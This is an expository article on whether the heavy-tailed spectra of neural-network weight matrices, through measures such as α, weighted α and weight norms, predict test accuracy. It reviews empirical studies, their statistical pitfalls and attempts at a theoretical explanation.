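The stable rank, which measures how evenly the squared weights are spread over directions, equals α here only by coincidence. In a perceptron with 512-neuron layers that Martin and Mahoney trained on CIFAR-10, one layer's largest eigenvalue roughly doubled during training while the sum of its squared weights hardly changed, so its stable rank halved. The spectral norm is the largest singular value, √λ_max, but the table gives the logarithm of its square, as Martin and colleagues do. A network's score is usually the average over its layers, and the simplest such score is the average α.

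Weighted α and the log α-norm both use the exponent, but they are scale measures because they also depend on the size of the weights. Martin and Mahoney (2019), in *Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies*, wanted to reconcile two ideas that seemed to conflict. Their theory associates better generalisation with a smaller α, and older work associates it with smaller norms, but a smaller α often comes with a larger norm. They proposed that α log λ_max is approximately the logarithm of the squared Frobenius norm. They derived this only for square random matrices with extremely heavy tails, where one eigenvalue dominates the sum of eigenvalues, and supported the other cases with simulations and measurements on real networks. If the approximation is good, weighted α adds little information beyond the norm.

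The logarithm also causes a problem when λ_max is below 1, because it becomes negative. For weights a tenth as large as in the example, λ_max is 0.06 and weighted α is −2.75. A lighter tail then makes the score more negative, which counts as an improvement on the usual reading that lower is better. Whether λ_max falls below 1 can depend on whether one divides WᵀW by N.

Like other shape measures, α can still change when individual neurons are rescaled. In the two-neuron network, rescaling only the first neuron by 10 changes the eigenvalues from 10.19 and 4.81 to 500.2 and 9.8, so their ratio rises from about 2 to 51.

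### The claimed good range

According to Mason-Williams and colleagues, the theory associates an α between 2 and 6 with well-trained layers, below 2 with overfitting, and above 6 with underfitting. Martin and colleagues (2020) expect a narrower range of 2 to 4 in well-trained networks, associate values near 2 with the best generalisation, and take values far above 6 as a sign that a power law may fit poorly. In the 2018 study, more than 80% of 106 dense layers from pretrained image and language networks had an α between 2 and 4, and nearly all the others were below 6.

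The estimate is also weakest in the upper part of the range. Martin and Mahoney consider it reasonable only between about 1.5 and 3.5. The formula gives a value of α even when the spectrum has no heavy tail. Mason-Williams and colleagues generated 10,000 random 512 × 512 layers and got values of α from 3.5 to 57, with a median of 9. About 17% were between 2 and 6.

### Too few eigenvalues

The final layer of a ten-class classifier has only ten eigenvalues, however many neurons feed into it. Martin and Mahoney left LeNet5's final layer out of their analysis for this reason. If the power law holds and the cut-off is known, the standard error of α is about (α − 1)/√n, where n is the number of eigenvalues in the tail. With ten eigenvalues and a true α of 3, the standard error is about 0.6. Choosing the cut-off from the same data adds uncertainty and usually leaves fewer than ten eigenvalues in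 the tail.

For 100 MNIST perceptrons, Mason-Williams and colleagues report standard errors of the mean, which imply that α varied between networks with a standard deviation of at most 0.4 in each of the first five layers. In the final layer, the standard deviation was about 8, although the mean was an ordinary 3.8. A few extremely large values can therefore dominate the average α of a small network. The variation in the final layer is a problem because that layer was the most informative one in the Small CNN Zoo.

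A common rule of thumb is to have at least 50 points in the tail. A layer of a Small CNN Zoo network, treated as a single matrix, has at most 16 eigenvalues. Pooling the nine 16 × 16 matrices of a convolutional layer would give 144, but only some of them would be in the tail. The Small CNN Zoo is therefore nearly useless for testing α, although trained predictors do very well on it. Most of the evidence about spectral measures comes from larger networks.

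### Is the tail a power law?

A straight stretch on a plot with logarithmic axes is weak evidence of a power law, because other distributions can look almost the same over a limited range. One example is the log-normal, the distribution of a quantity whose logarithm is Gaussian. Hodgkinson, Mahoney and colleagues acknowledge that the alternatives can be impossible to tell apart empirically. The usual test fits both distributions to the same tail and checks whether one makes the data significantly more likely.

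In the 2018 study, Martin and Mahoney tested the dense layers of image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Either a power law or a truncated power law (one that eventually falls off exponentially) fit every layer better than exponential, stretched exponential and log-normal distributions did.

Mason-Williams and colleagues found much less support for the power law. In the language model GPT2-Large, the comparison between a power law and a log-normal was inconclusive for all 145 layers. In a vision transformer, it was inconclusive for 43 of 50 layers and favoured the log-normal for the other 7. In ResNet34, a convolutional network, it was inconclusive for 27 of 37 layers and favoured the log-normal for the other 10. Small matrices cannot fully explain the disagreement with the 2018 study, since the matrices in GPT2-Large have more than a thousand eigenvalues each.

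A test may be inconclusive only because there are too few data, so Mason-Williams and colleagues pooled the eigenvalues of their 100 MNIST perceptrons, which gave 51,200 for each of the first five layers. The power law then fit better than the exponential but clearly worse than the log-normal and the stretched exponential. It also fit worse than the truncated power law, but this is weaker evidence because the truncated power law includes the pure power law as a special case and can never fit worse. The pooled result is good evidence against a power law in these networks. It is weaker evidence about large networks, because Martin and Mahoney had already found that small networks tend to have a random bulk with outliers.

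If the tail is log-normal, it has no single exponent. A log-normal tail curves downwards on logarithmic axes, so the fitted α increases as the cut-off moves up, and two layers with the same distribution can get different values if their cut-offs differ. But α is still 1 plus the inverse of the average logarithm of λᵢ/λ_min, so it measures how far the top eigenvalues spread above the cut-off, whatever their distribution, and could still track accuracy.

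### The effect of matrix shape

Elongated matrices have more tightly bunched eigenvalues than square ones, even when they are random. Hu and colleagues argue that this biases α, because a well-trained layer with an elongated matrix can look less heavy-tailed than an equally well-trained layer with a square one. Their example is the 512 × 100 final layer of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, trained on the 100-class dataset CIFAR-100. The usual fit may give this layer a high α, which would wrongly suggest that it is poorly trained. Averages of α over layers and comparisons between architectures would then depend partly on layer shape.

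A correction called FARMS divides every matrix into windows of the same aspect ratio, which may overlap. It calculates the eigenvalues of each window, pools them and fits α to the pooled values. Five 100 × 100 windows would cover most of the ResNet-18 layer and give 500 eigenvalues in total. For a convolutional layer, FARMS takes the same window from the matrix at each filter position, pools the eigenvalues across positions, fits α for each window and averages the α values.

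Using windows also increases the number of eigenvalues. A 512 × 10 final layer contains 51 separate 10 × 10 windows, which give 510 eigenvalues instead of ten. However, these eigenvalues belong to the windows, not the full layer. A correlation between neurons in different windows affects the layer's spectrum but not the spectrum of any window, so the corrected α measures something slightly different from the α of the full layer.

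The evidence for FARMS comes mainly from using it to train and compress networks. An existing method uses each layer's α to set its learning rate, with higher rates for layers that seem undertrained. Hu and colleagues found that ResNet and VGG image classifiers reached higher test accuracy when this method used the corrected α. The correction therefore seems to improve comparisons between layers of the same network. The result is only indirect evidence that the corrected α would rank trained networks well by test accuracy.

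## How closely do norms and spectral measures track accuracy?

In the largest early test of spectral scores, Martin and colleagues ran WeightWatcher on hundreds of published image classifiers and language models and compared the scores with the test accuracies that the publishers had reported. For each family of related image classifiers, they fitted a straight line between score and test error and calculated R² and Kendall's τ. Lower scores should go with lower test error, so a positive τ means that a score ranks networks in the expected direction.

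### Published networks

The table shows R² and τ for networks trained on ImageNet photographs. The two ResNet rows come from different online collections.

| Family | Networks | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted α | Log α-norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG | 8 | 0.88 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.93 | 0.92 / 0.93 | 0.96 / 0.93 |
| ResNet | 5 | 0.92 / 1.0 | 0.90 / 1.0 | 0.96 / 1.0 | 0.90 / 1.0 |
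| ResNet, second collection | 19 | 0.81 / 0.79 | 0.74 / 0.79 | 0.89 / 0.89 | 0.88 / 0.88 |
| DenseNet | 4 | 0.93 / 1.0 | 0.99 / 1.0 | 0.98 / 1.0 | 0.97 / 1.0 |

(The paper counts six VGG networks, but it plots eight, and the τ values fit eight.)

These are high values for a method that never runs the networks, but three of the four families are small. A random score would have a 1 in 24 chance of ranking the four DenseNets perfectly. Depth is a bigger problem. The five ResNets have 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers, and the deeper ones are more accurate, so counting layers would also give a τ of 1. The second ResNet collection is the best test because it is larger and varies in more than depth. There, weighted α puts about 5% of pairs in the wrong order, and the Frobenius norm about 10%.

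Martin and colleagues also report τ for 27 combinations of dataset and family, including networks trained on small images. The values below are averages of their results within each dataset.

| Dataset | Families | Log Frobenius norm | Log spectral norm | Weighted α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 13 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 0.81 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
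| SVHN | 5 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| CUB-200 (photographs of birds) | 2 | 0.94 | 0.94 | −0.27 |
| All | 27 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.64 |

Weighted α has a clear advantage on ImageNet, where the matrices are larger and the power-law fit uses more eigenvalues. Over all 27 families it does no better than the Frobenius norm, which needs no fit. Its τ is higher in 12 families, lower in 8, and the same in 7.

The individual scores are noisy. Among the eight CIFAR-10 ResNets, weighted α gets 0.71 and the Frobenius norm 0.64, a difference of one pair of networks out of 28. After looking at the plots, Martin and colleagues also removed two EfficientNets as outliers and the whole CIFAR-100 ResNeXt family, the only one that showed no trend with the norms. This probably inflates all the scores somewhat.

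The tables leave out the plain average of α over layers, the only score that depends purely on the shape of the spectrum. Martin and colleagues report that it predicts trends less well within a series of good networks, for instance as depth changes. They recommend it instead for telling well-trained networks from poorly trained ones. Their main example compares two OpenAI language models, GPT, which was trained on a deficient dataset, and GPT2-small, which has the same number of layers but was trained on a larger and better dataset. Weighted α is 7.01 for GPT and 9.62 for GPT2-small, so the worse model has the better score. Both norms also rank the pair wrongly, because many of GPT's layers have unusually small weights. The average α is lower for GPT2-small, as the theory predicts.

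An earlier study by Martin and Mahoney covered 13 families of ImageNet classifiers and found that weighted α did not follow the expected pattern in three of them. For example, the three FDMobileNets, small networks for mobile devices, have accuracies of 44.2, 56.2 and 65.3% and weighted α values of 6.40, 7.01 and 7.10, so weighted α rises with accuracy when it was predicted to fall.

Published networks differ in many ways, not all of them known to outsiders. Martin and Mahoney avoided this problem in the batch-size experiment described earlier by training a miniature AlexNet themselves. As the batches got smaller, its spectra became more heavy-tailed and its test accuracy rose. They took this as evidence that a smaller α goes with better generalisation, but it is weak evidence on its own because only the batch size changed. Smaller batches could separately cause the heavier tails and the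 higher accuracy. Jiang and colleagues give this kind of experiment, in which only one or two settings vary, as an example of how correlations mislead.

### Changing one setting at a time

To separate these effects, Jiang and colleagues varied batch size, dropout, learning rate, depth, optimiser, weight decay and width in every combination. With three values for each of these seven settings, this gave 3⁷ = 2,187 convolutional networks for CIFAR-10. They trained each one until its training loss fell to 0.01 and discarded those that never reached that level, so ranking the rest by generalisation gap gives nearly the same order as ranking them by test accuracy.

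For each setting, the table gives the average τ within groups of three networks that differed only in that setting. A positive value means the measure and the gap tend to increase together, as theory predicts.

| Setting that varies | Parameter norm | Distance from initial weights | Spectral bound | Path norm | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch size | 0.24 | −0.32 | −0.26 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
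| Dropout | −0.52 | −0.83 | −0.76 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Learning rate | 0.17 | −0.72 | −0.67 | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Depth | 0.33 | 0.53 | −0.91 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| Optimiser | 0.19 | −0.21 | −0.13 | 0.15 | 0.30 |
| Weight decay | 0.12 | −0.67 | −0.07 | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Width | −0.17 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Average of the seven | 0.05 | −0.34 | −0.43 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| All networks pooled | 0.07 | −0.26 | −0.54 | 0.37 | 0.48 |

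The parameter norm, which measures the overall size of the weights, is almost useless for predicting accuracy in this collection. The spectral bound, built on the product of the layers' spectral norms, does worse because its correlation has the wrong sign for all seven settings. With its sign reversed, it would have the highest pooled τ in the table. However, nobody had a theoretical reason to reverse it, and a score no longer relies on weights alone if its direction has to be learned from networks of known accuracy.

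Depth explains much of this failure. In this collection, deeper networks generalise better, but a product of norms tends to grow with every extra layer. Martin and colleagues avoid the problem by averaging the logarithms of the norms over layers instead of adding them up. For example, a 5-layer network with an average log norm of 0.5 has a sum of 2.5, while a 10-layer network with an average of 0.4 has a sum of 4.0. The deeper network has the lower average but the higher sum, so the two versions of the "spectral norm" rank the networks in opposite orders. This accounts for part of the disagreement between the two studies.

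Dropout also complicates the use of norms as predictors. Raising the dropout rate usually shrinks the generalization gap, but it was associated with larger norms. Jiang and colleagues suspect that dropout causes the norms to grow.

The path norm is the best of the measures that use only the final weights. It multiplies the weights along each route from an input to an output, squares the products and adds them up. The two-neuron network used earlier, with first-layer weights (1, 2) and (3, −1) and output weights 4 and 5, has four routes with products 4, 8, 15 and −5, so its path norm is 16 + 64 + 225 + 25 = 330. Rescaling a neuron leaves every product unchanged, so the path norm stays the same, whereas the parameter norm can change.

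The path norm's pooled τ of 0.37 is still modest, barely above the 0.36 of the depth-only measure described earlier. The path norm does contain more than depth, since its average τ over the seven settings is 0.31, against 0.11 for the depth-only measure. But it is less informative than the true gaps with random errors added, which gave Jiang and colleagues a τ of 0.44 when the errors had a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

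Sharpness tracks test accuracy most closely overall. It measures how far the weights can move, relative to the size of each weight, before the training error rises past a threshold. This requires the training images, so someone who has only the network cannot compute it.

These averages can conceal a complete failure. A measure that ranks networks perfectly under nine kinds of change and exactly backwards under the tenth still has an average τ of 0.8. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues therefore looked at the worst cases in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020). They used 1.6 million ranking evaluations to test 24 measures, adapted from those of Jiang and colleagues, in many environments, each a particular way of changing the networks or their training. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one environment. No measure was robust across both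 CIFAR-10 and SVHN, though some held up in 90% of the environments on SVHN alone.

A worst-case test is severe, since a score fails it by doing badly in just one of many environments. But it fits the situation that motivates weight-only scores. Someone who downloads a network without knowing how it was trained can't tell whether it comes from an environment where the score ranks networks in the wrong order.

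### The 2020 competition and a Simpson's paradox

Jiang and others organised a competition on predicting generalisation at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2020. They asked for a robust and general measure and evaluated entries with a score similar to the one in the 2019 study. The networks they released were later used to test the spectral measures. In their post-mortem, Martin and Mahoney analysed 96 VGG-like networks trained on CIFAR-10 and 54 trained on SVHN. These networks are grouped by depth, and within each group only settings such as batch size, dropout and weight decay vary.

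They compared a scale measure, the average log spectral norm, with a shape measure, the average α. Both were expected to be lower for more accurate networks, and the table shows whether each was.

| Score | Within groups of equal depth | CIFAR-10, all depths | SVHN, all depths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log spectral norm | Wrong direction | Wrong direction | Expected |
| Average α | Expected | Expected | Wrong direction |

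On SVHN, the relationship between each score and accuracy reverses when networks of different depths are pooled. This is Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds in every subgroup disappears or reverses when the subgroups are combined.

An invented example shows how it arises. There are six networks, three shallow and three deep, and a lower score should mean higher accuracy.

| Network | Depth | Score | Test accuracy |
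|---|---|---|---|
| A | Shallow | 2.0 | 86% |
| B | Shallow | 2.2 | 85% |
| C | Shallow | 2.4 | 84% |
| D | Deep | 3.0 | 92% |
| E | Deep | 3.2 | 91% |
| F | Deep | 3.4 | 90% |

The score orders all three pairs of shallow networks correctly, so τ = 1 for that group. The same is true of the deep networks. The other nine of the 15 pairs among the six networks each contain one shallow and one deep network. The score orders all nine incorrectly, because the deep network is more accurate but has the higher score. The pooled τ is therefore (6 − 9)/15 = −0.2.

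The reversal is stronger with more groups, because a larger share of the pairs then compare networks from different groups. With four depths and three networks at each, arranged in the same way, 12 pairs are ranked correctly and 54 incorrectly, so τ falls to −0.64.

A score that orders networks wrongly at every depth can still have a high pooled τ, which is more worrying for anyone reading a published correlation. If we change the sign of the score in the four-depth example, it orders every pair of equal depth wrongly but still gets a pooled τ of +0.64, about the average for the Frobenius norm and for weighted α across the 27 published families. Those families do not all vary in depth this way, but a good pooled τ cannot by itself show that a score would help to choose between two networks of the same design.

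Martin and Mahoney conclude that scale measures capture coarse differences, such as depth, and shape measures capture fine ones, such as the effects of batch size. They also propose that weighted α succeeds because its two factors correct each other's errors. On the SVHN networks, the paradox disappears when they use weighted α.

However, the correction depends on the relative sizes of the two changes. Suppose better training lowers a layer's α from 3.0 to 2.8 and raises its log λ_max from 0.50 to 0.52. Weighted α then falls from 1.50 to 1.46, as it should. If log λ_max rises to 0.55 instead, weighted α rises to 1.54 and the better network looks worse. The theory does not determine the relative sizes of these changes, so the cancellation on SVHN might not recur elsewhere.

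Among networks of equal depth, α varied with test accuracy in the expected direction in every group, making it the most consistent of the scores, although not always the strongest. Training accuracy was misleading for these networks. In most of the CIFAR-10 groups, the networks with the highest training accuracy had lower test accuracy, which Martin and Mahoney interpret as overtraining.

These results call for caution because the groups are small and the relation is weak in some of them. Martin and Mahoney excluded layers with an α of 8 or more from the average, on the grounds that the power law fits them badly. They also found the paradox by exploring the data, and they did not use the competition's own evaluation score. In addition, α and the spectral norm are not independent. In the CIFAR-10 groups, the strength of the rank correlation between them ranged from 0.12 to 0.91, so in some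 groups α ranked the models in nearly the reverse order of the spectral norm.

### Weight norm among networks that fit

The parameter norm did badly in Jiang and colleagues' collection of networks, where architecture, optimiser and dropout all varied. It does much better in a narrower task. *Tune without Validation* (Brigato and Mougiakakou, 2024) uses it to choose a learning rate and weight decay for a given architecture without setting aside validation images.

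A method called Twin trains one network for each combination of learning rate and weight decay on a grid, often 10 by 10. It treats the grid of final training losses as an image, with one pixel per network, and uses a segmentation algorithm to find the region with the lowest losses. From this region, it selects the network with the smallest weight norm.

The order of the two steps matters because very strong weight decay shrinks the weights so much that the network cannot fit even its training images. The smallest norm on the grid may therefore belong to a network that has learned nothing. Among the networks that do fit, a small norm indicates stronger regularisation and less overfitting. This explains why small weights are typical of networks that have learned little in the Small CNN Zoo, which contains many failed runs, but go with lower test loss inside Twin's low-loss region. Brigato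 and Mougiakakou found that the relation in that region is almost linear in 11 cases, which include convolutional networks, perceptrons and transformers. A rule that always prefers smaller weights, or always prefers larger ones, will therefore fail on any collection that contains both networks that fit their training images and networks that don't.

Across 34 combinations of dataset and architecture, the test accuracy of the network Twin chose was on average 1.3 percentage points below the best on the grid. The gap differed greatly between small and large training sets. The table compares Twin with two simpler rules, choosing the lowest training loss and choosing by performance on validation images. The first three rows are averages over four datasets with 30 to 80 training images per class.

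| Networks | Best on the grid | Lowest training loss | Validation images | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0, small datasets | 72.6 | 65.8 | 69.2 | 71.3 |
| ResNet-50, small datasets | 76.6 | 68.7 | 74.0 | 75.5 |
| ResNeXt-101, small datasets | 75.9 | 65.8 | 73.7 | 75.4 |
| Perceptron, CIFAR-10 | 66.1 | 65.1 | 65.9 | 65.4 |
| Compact transformer, CIFAR-10 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 87.3 | 86.7 |
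| ResNeXt-11, CIFAR-10 | 90.7 | 90.2 | 90.6 | 89.8 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 92.7 | 91.8 | 92.4 | 90.5 |
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.0 | 93.7 | 93.3 | 93.6 |

On the small datasets, where networks overfit easily, combining the weight norm with the training loss improves on the training loss alone by 5.5 to 9.6 points. It also does better than using a validation set, which has too few images to measure accuracy well. On the full CIFAR-10 training set, the training loss alone does better than Twin for four of the five architectures. With 5,000 images per class, the network that fits the training data best is usually also close to the most accurate, so the norm adds little.

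Twin also worked less well on networks pretrained on ImageNet. When the new images resembled ImageNet's, the best networks had weaker regularisation, and Twin's error rose to about 5 points on three datasets. Stopping the most heavily regularised runs early cut this error to 1 point or less. This suggests that interpreting a small norm requires knowing where training started as well as how well the network fits the training data.

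Twin needs the training losses of a grid of networks with the same architecture and data, so it cannot be used to judge a single downloaded network.

### A perceptron that loses its accuracy

Because Twin depends heavily on the training loss, a harder test for a score is whether it tracks a network's test accuracy as that accuracy changes while training accuracy stays perfect. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (Prakash and Martin, 2026) creates such a case with a small perceptron trained on MNIST. In grokking, a network fits its training data early but begins to classify test data correctly only much later.

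Their perceptron had two hidden layers of 200 ReLU neurons. They trained it on only 1,000 images, multiplied its initial weights by 8, and used no weight decay in the main experiment. Training ran for 10 million steps of 200 images each, or 2 million passes over the training set. Test accuracy was low at first, climbed after about 100,000 steps and peaked at about a million. It then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy stayed at 100%.

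| | 10⁵ steps | 10⁶ steps | 10⁷ steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test accuracy | Low | Highest | About 50% |
| α, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| α, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| α, average of the two | 4.0 | 2.9 | 1.1 |
| Outliers after shuffling, first layer | 0 | 0 | 7.5 |
| Outliers after shuffling, second layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The theory associates an α below 2 with overfitting, and both layers end up below 2. The norm of the weights does not indicate overfitting, because without weight decay it grows throughout training. A rule that a lower α is always better would choose the collapsed network, so the lower limit of 2 is essential. Distance from 2 alone does not distinguish the best network from the collapsed one, because the average α is 0.9 above 2 at the peak and 0.9 below 2 after the collapse.

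Prakash and Martin regard α as a secondary signal. Their primary one comes from shuffling all the weights within a layer, which should return the spectrum to the Marchenko–Pastur curve. After the collapse, some eigenvalues instead remain far above the curve's upper edge, and Prakash and Martin call these correlation traps.

A few extreme weights are enough to produce such outliers. Shuffling moves weights without changing their size, and the largest eigenvalue of WᵀW/N is always at least the largest squared weight divided by N. After the collapse, the first layer (N = 784) contained a weight of about −14.8, which guarantees an eigenvalue of at least 14.8²/784, or about 0.28. If the other weights had kept their initial standard deviation of about 0.165, the random edge would be at about 0.06. The outliers therefore reflect a heavy tail in the individual weights, which a histogram of the layer's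 weights would also show.

Extreme weights can also distort the fit of α, as Prakash and Martin acknowledge, so the low α may partly result from the same few weights. It is unclear whether α would have given any warning. In one passage they describe the fall below 2 as foreshadowing the collapse, but in another they place it just after the drop in accuracy.

With a weight decay of 0.01, the perceptron's accuracy fell only slightly and α levelled off near 2. Two outliers still appeared in the first layer and one in the second, so the presence of outliers is a poor guide to how much accuracy falls.

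Prakash and Martin add that an α near 2 does not guarantee good performance and that some very well-trained networks have layers far above 2. In their second experiment, a small transformer that learned addition modulo a fixed number also lost its test accuracy after very long training. This time α rose during the collapse, reaching about 3.1 in one layer, so checking only for an α below 2 would not have detected the problem.

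## Why would the spectrum of the weights say anything about generalisation?

Martin and Mahoney built their spectral scores before anyone had a theory of why they should work. A layer's eigenvalues contain no information about the test images, so any explanation has to involve how training changes the weights.

The informal explanation is that training images share patterns, and each pattern pushes the weights in much the same direction thousands of times. The singular values for those directions grow, leave the random bulk, and eventually form a tail. *SETOL* (Martin and Hinrichs, 2025) describes training as accumulating correlations in the large eigenvalues. If the patterns recur in new images, the network classifies those well too, so a heavier tail should accompany better test accuracy.

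### Large singular values have to point the right way

Wang, Engel and colleagues (2022), in *Spectral Evolution and Invariance in Linear-width Neural Networks*, tested this idea on a task with a known pattern. Each input was a random vector of 1,000 numbers. The value to predict depended mainly on one hidden direction in the input space, with a small contribution from the vector's length and some noise. They trained the same two-layer network of 1,500 neurons on 2,000 examples with different optimisers and learning rates. They compared the results with a kernel method, which is equivalent to a network whose weights barely move from their starting point.

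| Training method | Learning rate | Spectrum after training | R² | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent on all examples | 5.0 | Unchanged | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| SGD | 0.1 | Unchanged | 0.61 | 0.37 |
| SGD | 22.0 | Random bulk and one outlier | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| Adam | 0.092 | Heavy tail | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Kernel benchmark | – | – | 0.68 | 0.32 |

Only the networks whose spectra changed beat the benchmark. In the network with one outlier, the singular vector of the largest singular value aligned with the hidden direction, but only above a certain learning rate. Below that rate, the largest eigenvalue stayed attached to the bulk. When the target depended on five hidden directions, the eigenvectors of the Adam-trained network's 100 largest eigenvalues came close to spanning all five, and that network also generalised best.

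The informal explanation works here, but the same study contains a counterexample. Wang and colleagues drew the initial weights from a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous values. The spectrum was heavy-tailed both before and after training, yet the test loss was 1.48 and R² was −0.48, worse than always predicting the average. They concluded that heavy tails help only when the directions in the tail align with the features that determine the target.

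No spectral score can show whether this condition holds. The first matrix of the two-neuron network used earlier has rows (1, 2) and (3, −1), and it stretches inputs most in a direction close to the first input. Swapping the matrix's columns leaves the eigenvalues at 10.19 and 4.81, but the layer now stretches the second input most. If only the first input matters for the task, the original layer is useful, while the swapped one amplifies noise.

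The informal explanation must therefore also assume that ordinary training puts the largest singular values on useful directions. Cauchy initialisation is not ordinary, and the shuffling test that Prakash and Martin used would detect the extreme weights it produces. So the counterexample is stronger evidence against using α alone than against using α with that test.

### A derivation from statistical physics

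Martin and Hinrichs try to derive α and weighted α from a model that physicists used for simple neural networks in the 1990s. In that model a "teacher" neuron gives the correct answers and a "student" neuron learns to imitate it. The overlap R between their weight vectors is 1 when they point the same way, and the student's generalisation error is 1 − R.

The derivation replaces the two vectors with matrices. The teacher T is now a layer of the trained network under study, an N × M matrix. The students S are all the matrices whose spectra have the same limiting form as the teacher's. The overlap becomes the matrix SᵀT/N, and the squared "layer quality" is the weighted average, over all students, of the sum of its squared entries. For very wide layers, a known result on integrals over random matrices turns this average into a sum over the tail eigenvalues,

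Q² = Σ G(λᵢ),

where the function G depends only on the shape of the spectrum. Anyone applying the formula has to choose a model of that shape. With suitable choices and approximations, Martin and Hinrichs recover α and weighted α for layers with α = 2, and they extend the formulas to other layers by analogy.

This step replaces the physics model's original teacher, which defined the right answers, with the trained network itself. The layer quality therefore measures how well similar matrices would agree with the network, and its calculation uses no labels. It predicts accuracy only if layers that are easy to imitate in this sense are also the ones that have learned the task.

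The derivation also relies on simplifications that Martin and Hinrichs acknowledge. They treat each layer as statistically independent of the others. They also separate two terms of an integral as if the terms were independent, purely for mathematical convenience, and have not tested this assumption.

The value α = 2 is supposed to mark the boundary between generalising and overfitting. Martin and Hinrichs justify it by noting that a power law with α below 2 has infinite variance, but the variance is already infinite at α = 3. The mean of a power law without an upper limit is infinite only when α is 2 or less. The eigenvalues of a real layer have a finite mean and variance, but when α is below 2, a few of the largest account for much of the total.

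They add a second condition, that the logarithms of the tail eigenvalues sum to zero, or equivalently that these eigenvalues multiply to 1. They call this the ERG condition, after the exact renormalisation group, a technique from physics. It arises because switching from an average over students to an average over their eigenvalues introduces a factor that depends on this product, and the factor disappears when the product is 1.

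The five tail eigenvalues used earlier, 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 6, multiply to 54. To bring the product down to about 1, the tail would have to include smaller eigenvalues such as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.15. Almost any layer with eigenvalues on both sides of 1 has a cut-off that comes close to satisfying the condition, so the informative test is whether this cut-off falls where the power law begins. The result depends on how the matrix is scaled, since multiplying all the weights by 2 multiplies every eigenvalue by 4.

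Martin and Hinrichs conjecture that a layer is ideal when α is about 2, the ERG condition holds, and the components that matter for generalisation lie entirely in the tail. They tested this on small three-layer perceptrons trained on MNIST. They report that the two cut-offs came together as α fell towards 2, and that accuracy began to degrade once training went past this point. They could push α below 2 with very small batches, very large learning rates, or too few trainable weights for the task, and performance suffered.

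These tests support α = 2 as a warning level for small perceptrons trained in this way, but they don't show that the theory explains it. Martin and Hinrichs note that their derivation doesn't require the best quality to occur at α = 2; they take that value from earlier observations.

### A random matrix with an adjustable tail

Hodgkinson and colleagues ask where the heavy tail comes from. The most popular answer is the data. The covariance matrices of CIFAR-10 and many other datasets have power-law spectra, and under fairly general conditions a network's features inherit the exponent. But the data can't be the only source, because different architectures trained on the same dataset end up with different exponents.

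Their alternative is that architecture and training restrict which matrices can occur. The eigenvalues of a random symmetric matrix repel each other. Their joint density contains a factor |λᵢ − λⱼ| for every pair, so two nearly equal eigenvalues are improbable. Hodgkinson and colleagues study the high-temperature Marchenko–Pastur distributions, in which each factor is raised to the power κ/N for a matrix of size N. As κ grows, the spectrum approaches the ordinary Marchenko–Pastur curve. When κ is small, the eigenvalues hardly repel each other and the spectrum has a heavy tail.

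They interpret κ as a measure of how little structure the matrix has. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix made of a 100 × 100 grid of 10 × 10 blocks, their formulas give a κ of 1,000 without any restriction, about 10 if the matrix of eigenvectors has to be a Kronecker product of a small and a larger matrix, and 0 if everything off the diagonal is zero. Strong structure therefore produces a heavy tail even when no single entry is extreme, which agrees with measurements of trained weight matrices.

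The family also fits the stages that Martin and Mahoney found by changing the batch size. For a miniature AlexNet, κ was infinite for the spectra without a heavy tail and fell to 5.5 and then 1.9 as the tail grew. However, fitting the spectrum well does not yet explain accuracy. Hodgkinson and colleagues think their results agree with the conjecture that heavier tails mean better networks, but call it premature to link generalisation precisely to κ.

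### From trained features to the last layer's weights

Wilson, Hodgkinson, Mahoney and colleagues provided the missing link between the spectrum of the weights and generalisation in October 2026. They split a network into its last layer and everything before it. For n training images, the part before the last layer produces a matrix Φ with one row of features per image. The last layer's weight matrix W has one column for each of the m classes, and the outputs are ΦW. Each row of the label matrix Y has a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere.

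On this approach, features are good if many different last layers would turn them into the right answers. Suppose W is drawn at random from a Gaussian distribution and a little noise is added to the outputs. The probability of obtaining Y is the marginal likelihood of the features. The Bayes free energy is minus the logarithm of this probability, so lower is better. Apart from constants, it has two parts. The first is the trace of Yᵀ(ΦΦᵀ)⁻¹Y, which is large when the features make the labels hard to fit. The second is the log-determinant of ΦΦᵀ, which penalises features that could also have fitted many other labels.

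Both parts depend on the training data. The derivation removes this dependence by assuming that the noise is negligible and that W is the smallest set of weights for which ΦW = Y.

- The trace then becomes the trace of WᵀW, because W contains exactly the information about features and labels that this expression needs.
- Solving for the features gives ΦΦᵀ = Y(WᵀW)⁻¹Yᵀ. The product of its nonzero eigenvalues is det(YᵀY)/det(WᵀW), so the log-determinant becomes −log det(WᵀW) plus a term that depends only on the labels.

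The label term cancels between networks trained on the same dataset, which leaves, after rescaling,

F = (λ/2m) tr(WᵀW) − (1/2m) log det(WᵀW) + ½ log(2π/λ).

The constant λ sets how small the random last-layer weights are expected to be, and is not an eigenvalue. The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues of WᵀW and the determinant is their product, so F depends on W only through this spectrum.

As well as an exact fit with the smallest possible weights, the derivation requires several things of the network:

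- The loss is the squared error, whereas most classifiers minimise cross-entropy, which measures how little probability a network gives to the correct class.
- There are more features than classes, and the features of all the training images span only as many dimensions as there are classes. A ResNet50 trained on CIFAR-10 would have to squeeze its 2,048 features into ten dimensions.
- W is the last layer. For deeper layers, Wilson and colleagues offer a motivation but no derivation.

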